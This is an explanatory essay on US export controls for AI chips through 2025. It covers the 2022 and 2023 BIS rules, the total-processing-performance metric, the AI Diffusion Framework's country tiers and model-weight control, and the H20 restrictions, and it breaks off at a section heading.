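# US AI Chip Export Policy in 2025: From the AI Diffusion Rule to Chip Sales to China

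## How US controls on AI chips worked before 2025

US export controls on AI chips determine which buyers outside the United States may have the processors used to train and run AI models. The controls took their present form in October 2022, when the Biden administration cut China off from the fastest of these chips, most of them designed by the California company Nvidia. In 2025 the policy changed direction several times. The government published a worldwide licensing system in January and dropped it in May. In April it stopped sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, and in the summer it allowed them to resume. It also began a program to promote exports of complete American AI systems, and in December President Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20.

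Officials defended these steps partly with factual claims, for example about how good a chip China could make on its own. Trade talks, lobbying by Nvidia, the prospect of revenue and the change of administration are competing explanations. Judging between these explanations requires some knowledge of how the export controls work, and most of the controls were in place by the end of 2023.

### Licenses, and chips made abroad

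An export license is the government's permission to send a specific item to a specific buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Whether a shipment needs a license depends on what the item can do, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS keeps a list of controlled items with technical thresholds for each, and AI chips have had their own entry since 2022.

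Besides requiring licenses for some exports, BIS announces how it will treat applications for them. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses an application unless the applicant shows a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, it judges each application on its facts, without favoring either outcome. The government can therefore open or close a market without changing the list of controlled items. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* (Lewis, 2026) describes how the H200 became sellable when BIS moved applications for that class of chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

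Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them in Taiwan, so a law that covered only shipments leaving the United States would miss many of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covers them through foreign direct product rules. Its *Foreign Direct Product Rules* page explains that items made abroad with US technology may still fall under American regulations. A typical rule has a product part and a country part, and an item must meet both. The first covers goods that are the direct product of listed US technology or software, or that come from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. The second covers where the goods are going. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American software and machines, so a processor shipped from Taiwan to Shanghai can still need a US license even if it never enters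 the United States.

The same rule also restricts Chinese chip designers. In 2020, BIS used it to extend US controls to any firm making chips for Huawei with US technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). BIS added a version for AI chips in 2022. It later extended that version to many more destinations, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

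### October 2022: a rule with two tests

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a license for China if it met both of two thresholds. The first was a processing speed of at least 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The second was a data transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, excluding the chip's own working memory. The second threshold made sense because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results, and slow links hold back the whole group.

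Nvidia's A100, then the main chip used for AI, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, and the chip's links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS evidently set its thresholds to cover the A100.

BIS justified the rule by saying that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and improve calculations for designing nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and that Chinese authorities were using AI to surveil citizens. It also cited "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of merging its civilian and defense industries, which makes it hard to tell a harmless customer from a military one. That difficulty explains why the rule covered the whole country and why BIS set a presumption of denial for these chips.

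The rule was an "interim final rule", meaning BIS put it into force before taking comments. Companies complained, and BIS answered a year later that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts.

The controls covered only chips that met both tests, one for computing speed and one for the speed of the links between chips, so a chip that failed either could still be sold to China. The Congressional Research Service reports that Nvidia kept the computing speed of its A100 and H100, slowed their links to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. The slower links were only a modest handicap, since engineers can arrange a training run so that the chips exchange less data or keep calculating while they wait for it.

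### October 2023: total processing performance

By the following autumn BIS had reached much the same view. Certain chips outside the 2022 limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", it wrote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It threw out the link-speed test altogether and rebuilt the control on a single measure of speed, total processing performance, or TPP:

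TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the operation)

The 2 is there because chipmakers count a multiplication and the addition that follows as two operations, so the first two terms together are usually just the speed on the data sheet. For the H100, that speed is about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 = 15,824

If a chip works at several bit lengths, its highest score counts. The calculation uses the chip's speed on "dense" data. Nvidia advertises a speed twice as high for the H100, but that figure applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip.

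Large amounts of computing can be measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to 15,824 TPP. BIS still uses TPP in its rules. A rule it issued in November 2026 requires licenses for chips going to data centers that give Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100-equivalents (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

A limit on TPP alone would have left another loophole. Nvidia could have split the H100 into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of 3,956, which is below 4,800, and a buyer could have ordered four times as many. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The H100 measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is 19.4, and a quarter of the chip would have the same density. To get under a density limit, a designer has to make a chip that is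 slow for its size, which wastes expensive silicon.

For chips meant for data centers, the two measures together produced three zones:

- BIS required a license at a TPP of 4,800 or more, or at 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92. For China it kept the presumption of denial.
- Just below that, the seller had to notify BIS, which then had 25 days to decide whether to let the sale go ahead without a license. This zone ran from a TPP of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or from 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.
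- Anything slower could go to China without a license or a notice under this control.

Chips for gaming and other consumer uses got gentler treatment.

The A800 and H800 fell into the top zone because Nvidia had never reduced their speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also seen reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China, so it required a license for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), a BIS press release, lists the further changes. BIS extended the presumption of denial to all 22 countries under a US arms embargo and began to require licenses, with a presumption of approval, for other countries through which chips might be diverted. It only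 asked for comments on remote access, meaning the use of chips over a network by a customer who never receives them.

The second rule closed the gap that the first had left. Within weeks, Nvidia had announced three new chips for China, the most important of which was the H20. According to trade reports, it performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. The H20 is a cut-down H100 with the same area of silicon, so its performance density is 2.9. Both numbers are just below the thresholds for notification, which are 2,400 for TPP and 3.2 for density.

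### What TPP leaves out

Nvidia had cut most of the H20's computing speed but kept its memory. The H20's memory figures below come from Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. The other figures are Nvidia's advertised specifications for the server versions of each chip, with TPP calculated as above. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200.

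| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H100 | 15,824 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | 15,824 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 180 GB | about 8 TB/s |

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), but it has more memory and moves data in and out of that memory faster. These memory advantages matter more for some uses than for others.

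Training is mostly arithmetic because each time a chip fetches some of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), it uses them in many calculations on a large batch of text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on a trillion tokens would therefore take about 4.2 × 10²³ operations. At full advertised speed, one H100 would need about 4,900 days and one H20 about 33,000. Real runs use thousands of chips and never reach full speed, but the ratio between the two chips stays roughly the same.

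Running a trained model is different, because it writes one token at a time and the chip has to read all the model's parameters for each. At 8 bits each, 70 billion parameters take up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read that much about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, which limits how many tokens per second a single user can get. Calculation speed matters little here, since the H20 spends some 17 milliseconds per token reading and needs only half a millisecond for the calculations. The H20, which BIS left uncontrolled, is therefore better for this job than the banned H100.

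The split between training and running models is less clean in practice. A company serving many users at once can use each read of the parameters for all of them, which makes arithmetic speed matter more, as does processing a long prompt. Much recent training has a model write thousands of trial answers and rewards the good ones, and writing those answers is the same work as running the model. An H20 is therefore probably more useful for training than its TPP suggests. BIS has since taken memory into account. Lewis notes that its limits for the H200 class require a TPP under 21,000 and a bandwidth under 6.5 terabytes per second, which includes the H200 and excludes the B200.

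### Denial and diffusion

Two ideas about the purpose of chip policy underlie the technical limits. One is denial, which means withholding chips or models from a rival to preserve a lead. The other is diffusion, which means spreading one's own chips and models abroad to win markets and influence.

The best argument for denying China American chips is that it has the researchers, data and electricity for AI but lacks the chips. It cannot buy the best chipmaking equipment, so its own processors are weaker and scarcer. Lewis puts Huawei's best available chip at 60 percent of the H100's performance, with nothing close to an H200 due before the end of 2027. If that is right, buying American chips gives China computing power that it could not have produced itself for years. BIS also cannot easily check a buyer's promise to keep the chips away from the military. In *Export Control Loopholes*, testimony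 to Congress, former White House official McGuire (2025) called the controls "one of the most powerful tools available to U.S. policymakers" in the competition with China.

The argument for diffusion is that selling American chips abroad keeps buyers from turning to rivals such as Huawei. Programmers who use Nvidia's chips write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and would have to redo much of that work to switch to another maker's chips. A Chinese firm that cannot buy from Nvidia becomes a customer of Huawei, and its money and programmers help Huawei improve. Becher quotes David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, saying that by selling older chips "we can deprive Huawei of having this giant market share." The longer one expects the contest to last, the more market share matters and the stronger the argument becomes. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025)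 argues that the competition is a marathon, and that national security circles are wrong to see it as a sprint to artificial general intelligence, though this view does not by itself imply selling to China.

The case for diffusion is weaker in China because Beijing wants to stop relying on American chips whatever Washington does. The Congressional Research Service points out that Chinese policy already aims at self-reliance and puts pressure on foreign firms as domestic ones catch up, so dependence on Nvidia may last only as long as China needs it. This is a much smaller problem in countries without a company like Huawei. The problem with denial is leakage, since the A800 and the foreign subsidiaries both appeared within a year of the first rule. Controls may also push Chinese firms toward domestic chips that they would otherwise have ignored.

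The strategies really conflict only over China and countries that might pass chips on to it. Elsewhere, a government can pursue both. The January 2025 Diffusion Framework rule combined wide sales with limits.

### Four questions for a change of policy

The most concise case for selling in Becher's guide comes from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary: "You want to keep one step ahead of what they can build." Taken literally, this means the best chip the United States should sell depends on the best chip China can make, which can be measured.

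A measurable fact of this kind, which could justify changing policy when it changes, is an indicator. Chinese chip output is one, and the gap between American and Chinese models is another. Officials can mention an indicator without having acted on it, though, so it helps to put the same four questions to every decision:

1. Did officials name a measurable fact as their reason?
2. Had that fact changed since the last decision?
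3. Did the change point the way the policy moved?
4. Did officials write down what would reverse the decision?

The second question rules out factors that didn't change. Military-civil fusion was as real in 2025 as in 2022, so it may explain why controls exist, but not why they loosened in one month and tightened in another. The third question rules out facts that could have justified any move, since they can't explain why officials chose a particular one. For example, a rise in Chinese chip output might persuade one official that denial has failed and another that it needs to be stricter.

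The October 2023 rule was mostly well justified. BIS cited evidence that chips the 2022 rule did not restrict could train models nearly as well as chips it did. This evidence was new, since Nvidia had designed the A800 and H800 in response to the 2022 rule, and it supported the tighter limits BIS adopted. However, BIS set numerical thresholds without tying future changes to any measurement, so a later administration could raise or lower them without showing that circumstances had changed.

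## January 2025: the AI Diffusion Framework

The October 2023 rule required licenses for chip exports to countries that might pass them on to China, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and BIS now had to negotiate large sales there. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) describes how G42, an Emirati AI company, gave up its holdings in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took on Microsoft as a partner to get Nvidia chips. Those talks took months, and other countries across the Gulf and Southeast Asia were also planning data centers.

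On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published a general system to replace this deal-by-deal approach. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required licenses for chip exports to the whole world, set out who could buy how much and on what terms, and for the first time controlled AI models as well as chips. It took legal effect at once, but companies had until May 15 to comply. BIS said the delay would allow time to study the rule and comment on it. The delay also left the rule to the Trump administration, which never enforced the limits described below. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its officers not to enforce the requirements due to start on May 15.

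### Three groups of countries

BIS (2025) required a license to send any chip in the top zone of the 2023 rule, such as an H100, to any destination. It also applied the foreign direct product rule for AI chips worldwide, so a processor shipped from TSMC's plant in Taiwan to São Paulo needed a license just like one shipped from California. The rest of the rule is mostly exceptions to this requirement. *Silent Saboteurs*, a Rhodium Group study by Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025), points out that slower chips such as the H20 stayed outside the system and did not count against any country's limit.

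The framework gave eighteen allies nearly unrestricted access to AI chips: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A buyer in any of them could import as many chips as it liked after signing one certificate, in which it promised, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group.

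The list leaves out 19 of NATO's 32 members, including Poland and the Baltic states, and 17 of the European Union's 27 members. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Harithas (2025) infers that BIS applied an unofficial second test of how well a country polices re-exports.

The most restricted group consisted of China, Russia, Iran and the other countries under a US arms embargo, along with Macau. Little changed for them because BIS kept its presumption of denial for license applications, including those for their companies' operations abroad.

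All other countries fell into a middle group of about 120, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The group included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Yemen. These countries could receive American chips, but only in limited amounts.

A company's place in the system depended on its ultimate parent as well as its location. The carmaker Volvo is based in Sweden, which was on the list of allies, but the Chinese company Geely owns most of it. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, concludes that BIS would have treated Volvo as Chinese.

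### How many chips a middle-group country could have

BIS wrote its limits in TPP. The last column converts them to H100-equivalents, rounded.

| Route into a middle-group country | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses, per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same, if the government signs an agreement with Washington | up to 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
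| National validated end user, per company per country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000 rising to 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user | shares of the company's own total | no fixed number |

The low-volume exception let universities, hospitals and small firms buy chips without a license and without using up their country's allocation. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to qualify. The exception loosened the rules for buyers in the Gulf and Central Asia, who had previously needed a license for even one controlled chip.

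Larger orders went through ordinary licensing. BIS would presume approval until a country's licensed chips reached 790 million TPP and refuse everything after that. The limit covered 2025 through 2027, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, equivalent to 7,900 H100s. A country's allocation was six times that, but all its buyers without special status had to share it.

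Companies could avoid the national allocation by becoming validated end users, a status BIS gives to buyers it has vetted. One of the two versions for data centers, national status, let a company build them in one named country, up to a limit that rose each quarter. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it was open to companies from anywhere except the embargoed countries, with some limitations.

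Universal status was only for companies from the United States and the 18 allies. One approval let such a company build in any country outside the embargoed group, within three limits on its total AI computing power:

- no more than 25 percent outside the United States and the 18 allies;
- no more than 7 percent in any single middle-group country;
- for American companies, no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

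Both versions came with many security conditions. A company had to end its dependence on advanced Chinese chips and networking gear, meet the US government's "FedRAMP High" standard for cloud security, vet its staff for ties to the Chinese state, and post a roving guard or install an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. BIS also banned windows in server rooms. An applicant for national status also had to hand over its customer list and show that it could prove the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested timing signals between the chips and nearby secure servers, because the signals would take longer if a chip had been moved far away.

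### Planning a data center in Malaysia

A hypothetical American cloud company owns 600,000 H100-equivalents, with 400,000 in the United States, 120,000 in allied countries and 40,000 each in India and Brazil. It wants to put 60,000 in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

The low-volume exception would give the buyer 1,700 chips a year, which is too few. An ordinary license would not work either, because Malaysia's whole allocation is 49,900 chips and other buyers have a claim on it too.

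So the company applies for universal status. BIS planned to decide complete applications within 30 days where appropriate, but four government departments had a say, and the company then had to give notice 180 days before the first chip reached a new site. Suppose it gets that far. The new chips bring its total to 660,000, and it runs the three checks:

- Outside the US and its allies: 140,000 of 660,000, or 21 percent. This passes.
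- Inside the United States: 400,000 of 660,000, or 61 percent. This passes.
- In Malaysia alone: 60,000 of 660,000, or 9.1 percent. This fails.

The company can install at most about 45,000 chips in Malaysia, the number *x* for which *x* / (600,000 + *x*) = 0.07. To keep all 60,000 there, it would need a total of 857,000, so it would have to install another 197,000 elsewhere. For each chip in Malaysia, it must have about 13 in other countries. Since it may also reach the 25 and 50 percent limits, the simplest place for most of those chips is the United States.

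In the second quarter of 2025, a Malaysian company with national status had a ceiling of exactly 60,000 H100-equivalents. It could therefore have built the whole project if it had met the security conditions and BIS had accepted the Malaysian government's assurances. The American company could also have applied for national status.

Harithas expected Oracle's announced $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia to break the 7 percent limit. Patel and colleagues, who track individual data centers, put Oracle far over the limit and Microsoft very close to it.

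### The control on model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model, and a file is much easier to smuggle than a warehouse of chips. BIS therefore added the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private, to its control list as ECCN 4E091. Sending these weights abroad required a license. BIS exempted transfers within the allied group and to allied companies' secure facilities elsewhere, and presumed denial for any company from outside the group.

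BIS also treated a data center full of controlled chips like a factory whose products fall under US export law. Model weights trained on those chips in Indonesia, for example, were covered even if no American had worked on them. Validated end users could not train a controlled model outside the allied group or rent chips to an outsider to train one. They could adapt an existing controlled model there, using up to a quarter of the operations used to train the original. Ordinary use of a finished model over the internet stayed legal.

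The control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, more than twice what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the strongest open-weight models. The Carnegie Endowment notes that no model had reached the threshold when BIS published the rule.

BIS designed the threshold to rise as published models improved. It exempted all published weights and any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. If a company published a model whose performance took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, closed models trained with fewer operations would no longer be controlled, because a thief would gain little from stealing what anyone could download. The publisher could be anyone, so a Chinese company could have raised the American threshold by publishing a good enough model.

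This is the only part of the framework that would have changed automatically based on a measurement of the outside world. BIS put no such mechanism into the chip limits and promised only to review later years' allocations annually with the departments of State, Energy and Defense.

Training operations were difficult to count. Developers often train a model partly on text that another model has generated. If a closed model's output accounted for more than 10 percent of a new model's training operations, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that text to the new model's total. Patel and colleagues doubt that anyone could calculate this total reliably. The count depends on how heavily the chips were used, which is much harder to establish for generating text than for training.

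Without this control, the chip allocations would not have stopped middle-group countries from training frontier models. At 40 percent of its advertised speed, one H100 would take about 2.9 million days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A buyer using the low-volume exception once, with 1,700 chips, would need almost five years, while a country that put its entire allocation into one cluster could finish in about two months. Harithas describes the aim as keeping middle-group countries at least a generation behind the frontier. For the larger countries, that depended more on who was allowed to train which models than on how many chips they had.

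### What officials were betting on

BIS first justified the rule on security grounds, writing that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and make mass surveillance easier. It cited American intelligence and homeland security assessments. It also wrote that the models could bring benefits in health, education and food supply if vetted companies ran them under secure conditions. The White House added a commercial aim, ensuring that "the world's AI runs on American rails", and said the United States should not offshore the technology. Goujon and colleagues inferred three purposes from the rule's design: to keep frontier training in the United States and trusted countries, to tie other countries to American infrastructure before China could offer its own, and to deny China both chips and closed models.

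The framework depends on the premise that computing power decides leadership in AI. In the RAND paper *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Heim (2025) describes computing power as the means by which the United States meant to shape the spread of AI. Chips are convenient to control because customs officers can count them and very few companies make them. It is less clear that a lead in chips produces a lead in the rest of AI.

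One week after BIS published the rule, DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model at a small fraction of the price, and many people concluded that chips mattered less than Washington thought. Goujon and colleagues disagree, arguing that efficient methods spread and that an American laboratory that learns to do more with each chip will use the same number of chips to train a better model. That seems right about the race at the frontier, but it does little to support the model-weight control. As methods improve, developers can reach a dangerous level of ability with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the control does not cover models trained below that threshold.

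Whether the rule was justified also depends on a forecast of how soon AI will change the economy, a subject on which an export agency has no special knowledge. Patel and colleagues say the prevailing view in government was that access to computing power over the next few years would settle the global order for decades. They think the rule was justified if that view is right. If AI takes longer to change the economy, they think the rule was shortsighted and would damage American companies for little gain.

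Officials also expected the American lead in chips to last, and to widen as Western data centers installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips from late 2024. They had decent grounds for this, because the United States and its partners had cut China off from extreme ultraviolet lithography, which chipmakers use to print the finest circuits. Harithas cites an estimate that the best Blackwell chip performed 2,250 trillion operations per second, 5.6 to 8 times as many as the 280 to 400 trillion of Huawei's Ascend 910B.

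But Chinese factories could still make reasonably advanced chips with older machines by exposing each layer several times, as TSMC and Samsung once did. The Financial Times had reported, citing anonymous sources, that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had raised the usable share of the Ascend chips it made from 20 to 40 percent in a year. Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies made much of the equipment, had refused to stop servicing machines already in China. Goujon and colleagues call the American strategy flawed as long as that gap remains. They also note that Huawei had about six months' warning of the December 2024 ban on advanced memory chips, which gave it time to stockpile them. BIS could not solve either problem through the Diffusion Framework, which governed exports to the rest of the world, so the lead it wanted to use as leverage depended on other rules and on foreign governments.

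The remaining assumption was that buyers who disliked the American terms had no other supplier. In early 2025 that was close to true. SemiAnalysis projected that by the end of the year China would have made 1.8 million of Huawei's Ascend chips, while American laboratories and cloud companies would have 14.3 million AI processors in the United States alone, most of them much faster. Of the 263 AI models whose hardware the research group Epoch AI could identify, only two had used Ascends. Huawei was building data centers abroad, especially in the Middle East and North Africa, but none of them had the hardware for AI.

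Harithas agrees that China could not fill the gap soon, then lists three conditions that would have to keep holding: compliance would have to cost less than switching, alternative chips would have to remain too inefficient even for mid-range work, and Chinese technology would have to develop no faster than Washington expected. All three could change within the three years the rule covered.

### Objections, and what defenders answered

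Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, which Oracle called "by far history's worst government technology idea." The Carnegie Endowment notes that their opposition was partly self-interested, since the rule limited what they could sell and where they could build. Their broader argument for spreading American chips was that customers who found them hard to get would turn to Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent.

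Officials had spent much of the previous year considering whether buyers would turn to Chinese chips. They replied that China could not meet its own demand and was still smuggling, stockpiling and importing Western chips, so it would have few to export. Their argument was the stronger one for 2025. The companies' case was about later years, when China might produce more chips and customers might already have reasons to want a second supplier. The Carnegie Endowment concedes that American leverage could erode as China learns to make advanced chips at scale.

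Analysts also objected that the limits would cover fewer chips with each new generation, because BIS set them in TPP and newer chips have more TPP each. The country allocation of 49,900 H100s equals about 22,000 B200s, or 13,000 of the GB300s due in late 2025. Patel and colleagues observe that one company could use up a country's allocation with a single cluster costing around $1 billion.

Harithas describes the limits as shrinking, which is a little misleading, since 790 million TPP represents the same amount of computing power in any generation of chip. The allocation shrinks only relative to what the leading companies have. If the rule was meant to keep middle-group countries behind the frontier, this relative decline served that purpose. It was still a loss for a government hoping to serve its own hospitals and businesses with current models, and Harithas suggests revising the limits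 every year.

The rule affected cloud companies differently. Patel and colleagues accuse Microsoft, Amazon and Google of regulatory capture, meaning that the rule served the companies it regulated. Those three already had most of their chips at home, so they did not have to change anything to meet the 50 and 75 percent requirements, and they had the staff to deal with 19 sets of conditions. A smaller cloud company from a middle-group country faced slower approval and closer scrutiny over Chinese equipment. Harithas points out that data center owners in those countries often build with borrowed money and need tenants immediately, so many would have leased their space to a large American cloud company instead of waiting for their own license.

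Defenders of the rule replied that this effect was intended. Officials wanted American cloud companies to act as gatekeepers, because BIS can audit a few large firms but cannot inspect every server room in Southeast Asia. Their model was the G42 deal, which Microsoft supervised. Defenders could also point out that the national status allowed leading local companies up to 320,000 H100-equivalents per country, a large number by the standards of early 2025. Neither argument does much to address the case of Oracle, an American company that had invested in a country the rule restricted.

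Critics worried about evasion as well as the rule's burdens. The low-volume exception applied per buyer, so about 30 shell companies buying 1,700 H100s each could have assembled a country's entire allocation in a year without a license. BIS counted all of a parent company's purchases together and required sellers to file the buyer's certificate within 30 days. These measures created a record but could only catch a shell company whose owner was known. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to get around the rule, as it had already used networks of shell companies to buy chips and chipmaking tools.

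Chinese firms could also keep renting American chips abroad for anything short of training a frontier model. The White House said this was deliberate, to let ordinary business from telecommunications to banking continue. Patel and colleagues see another advantage in allowing rentals, because Washington can cut off a customer who rents chips far more easily than one who owns them.

The framework hurt both the plans and the standing of middle-group governments. Malaysia had the most to lose. Its data centers were on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, with nearly half of that capacity designed for Nvidia's best chips. By Nvidia's specifications, a server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the chips in the country allocation would have used about 64 megawatts. The remaining chips would have had to come from companies with validated status, but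 much of Malaysia's expected business was with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which could not get that status. In India, Reliance Industries was planning a 3-gigawatt campus, and a Brazilian developer had proposed one of 4.75 gigawatts.

Defenders replied that few countries would ever buy 50,000 advanced chips, that most of the world's AI data centers were already in the United States and allied countries, and that a government wanting more chips could double its allocation by signing an agreement. The Gulf states had something to gain because their companies could replace a series of individual licenses with a single status.

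Harithas accepts most of the arithmetic but thinks the reply doesn't address the grievance. He argues that telling a country it was never going to win is different from telling it that it may not try. The rule contained no path by which a middle-group country could join the 18. He expected governments to accept the terms in public and hedge in private, by pooling money for simpler chips of their own or by building on open-weight models, where Chinese companies were becoming the main suppliers. Such chips were a distant prospect in 2025, since even China was struggling to make good ones, but the models could already be downloaded, and limits on chip exports couldn't prevent that.

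The rule had support in both parties. In a January 2 letter, the House committee on competition with China had urged the Biden administration to go ahead with it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised its approach in the Wall Street Journal. In February, Harithas predicted that the Trump administration would probably keep and expand the rule, because a president who liked to bargain could use 120 countries' need for chips in negotiations. BIS had received 67 public comments on the rule by mid-May (BIS 2025).

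## April 2025: a license requirement stops H20 sales to China

The Diffusion Framework did not change the rules for Nvidia's H20, which was still slow enough for Chinese companies to buy without a license. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that every H20 bound for China now needed a license, and sales stopped until the summer.

### How Nvidia designed the H20

Nvidia built the H20 to stay just under the October 2023 limits (Patel, Nishball and Xie, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, 2023). BIS had set no limit on memory, so Nvidia gave the chip six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that sits beside the processor. The H100 has five, as Heim explains in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*.

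With the link-speed test gone, Nvidia also restored the fast links between chips. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* lists the H20's links at 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 400 for the H800, which BIS had just restricted.

The H20 is a poor chip for training, but a buyer can partly make up for that by using more of them. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100, so matching that cluster's processing speed would take about 13,700 H20s. Leicht argues in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* that a country with only H20s lacks the computing power to build a competitive frontier model. The totals for early 2025 mostly support him. A million H20s have the processing speed of about 150,000 H100s. That is less than xAI had in Colossus, a single data center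 in Memphis, but more than enough to train a model like V3.

The H20 beats the H100 at running models, a task that doesn't use most of the arithmetic capacity Nvidia cut. Somala reports in *Ban the H20* (March 2025) that chips typically use only about 10 percent of their arithmetic capacity while generating text, compared with 30 to 50 percent in training.

The extra memory also lets an H20 serve more people at once than an H100. While generating text, a model stores data on every earlier token, called the key-value cache, and rereads it for each new token. For a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, the cache takes about a third of a megabyte per token. If the model's parameters take up 70 gigabytes, an H100 has 10 gigabytes left, enough for about 30,000 tokens, and an H20 has 26 gigabytes left, enough for about 79,000. If each user's conversation runs to 10,000 tokens, the H100 can hold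 three conversations and the H20 seven.

### What DeepSeek's R1 showed

Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes two opposite reactions in Washington to the release of R1 in January 2025. Some observers concluded that restricting chips could not preserve an American lead, while others thought the controls should also cover chips like the H20. The Brussels think tank ECIPE leans toward the first view and writes that limits on computing power will not cripple algorithmic innovation.

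The dates weaken the first reading. Nvidia announced the H800 in March 2023 and could sell it until that October, so DeepSeek's main training chips were legal when Nvidia sold them. R1 is therefore evidence about the 2022 rule, whose link-speed test did not stop a Chinese company from training a model close to the frontier. It is much weaker evidence about the 2023 rule, because companies were still using chips they had bought before it. Somala estimates that export controls on AI hardware need one or two years to take full effect, and calls DeepSeek's success a failure of calibration.

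DeepSeek's design suggests that the 2022 limits were a burden. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst quoted in Willison (2025), argued that the company's engineering choices make sense only if it was restricted to H800s. He thought that with H100s it would probably have used a larger cluster and fewer workarounds. DeepSeek's chief executive had also said that the company's problem was chip bans rather than money.

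R1 showed that Chinese researchers could come close to matching the best American models under these constraints. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that DeepSeek "did not come out of nowhere" and warns Western governments against treating China as beaten.

DeepSeek's list price for R1 was $2.19 per million output tokens, about 27 times less than the $60 OpenAI listed for o1. Somala treats that ratio as the difference in what the models cost to run and suggests that such efficiency could outweigh a large American advantage in hardware. But list prices include whatever profit the sellers add, so the ratio doesn't establish how much more efficient R1 is.

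R1 strengthened the case that the H20 mattered because it is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers and so generates far more text per question than an ordinary chatbot. Chinese orders for H20s jumped after DeepSeek's releases.

DeepSeek, however, had found a way to shrink the key-value cache by more than 90 percent. Somala notes that this makes arithmetic speed the main limit again for short and medium-length tasks. The H20's advantage over the H100 is therefore smaller for models built like DeepSeek's, except on very long texts.

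### The calls to restrict it

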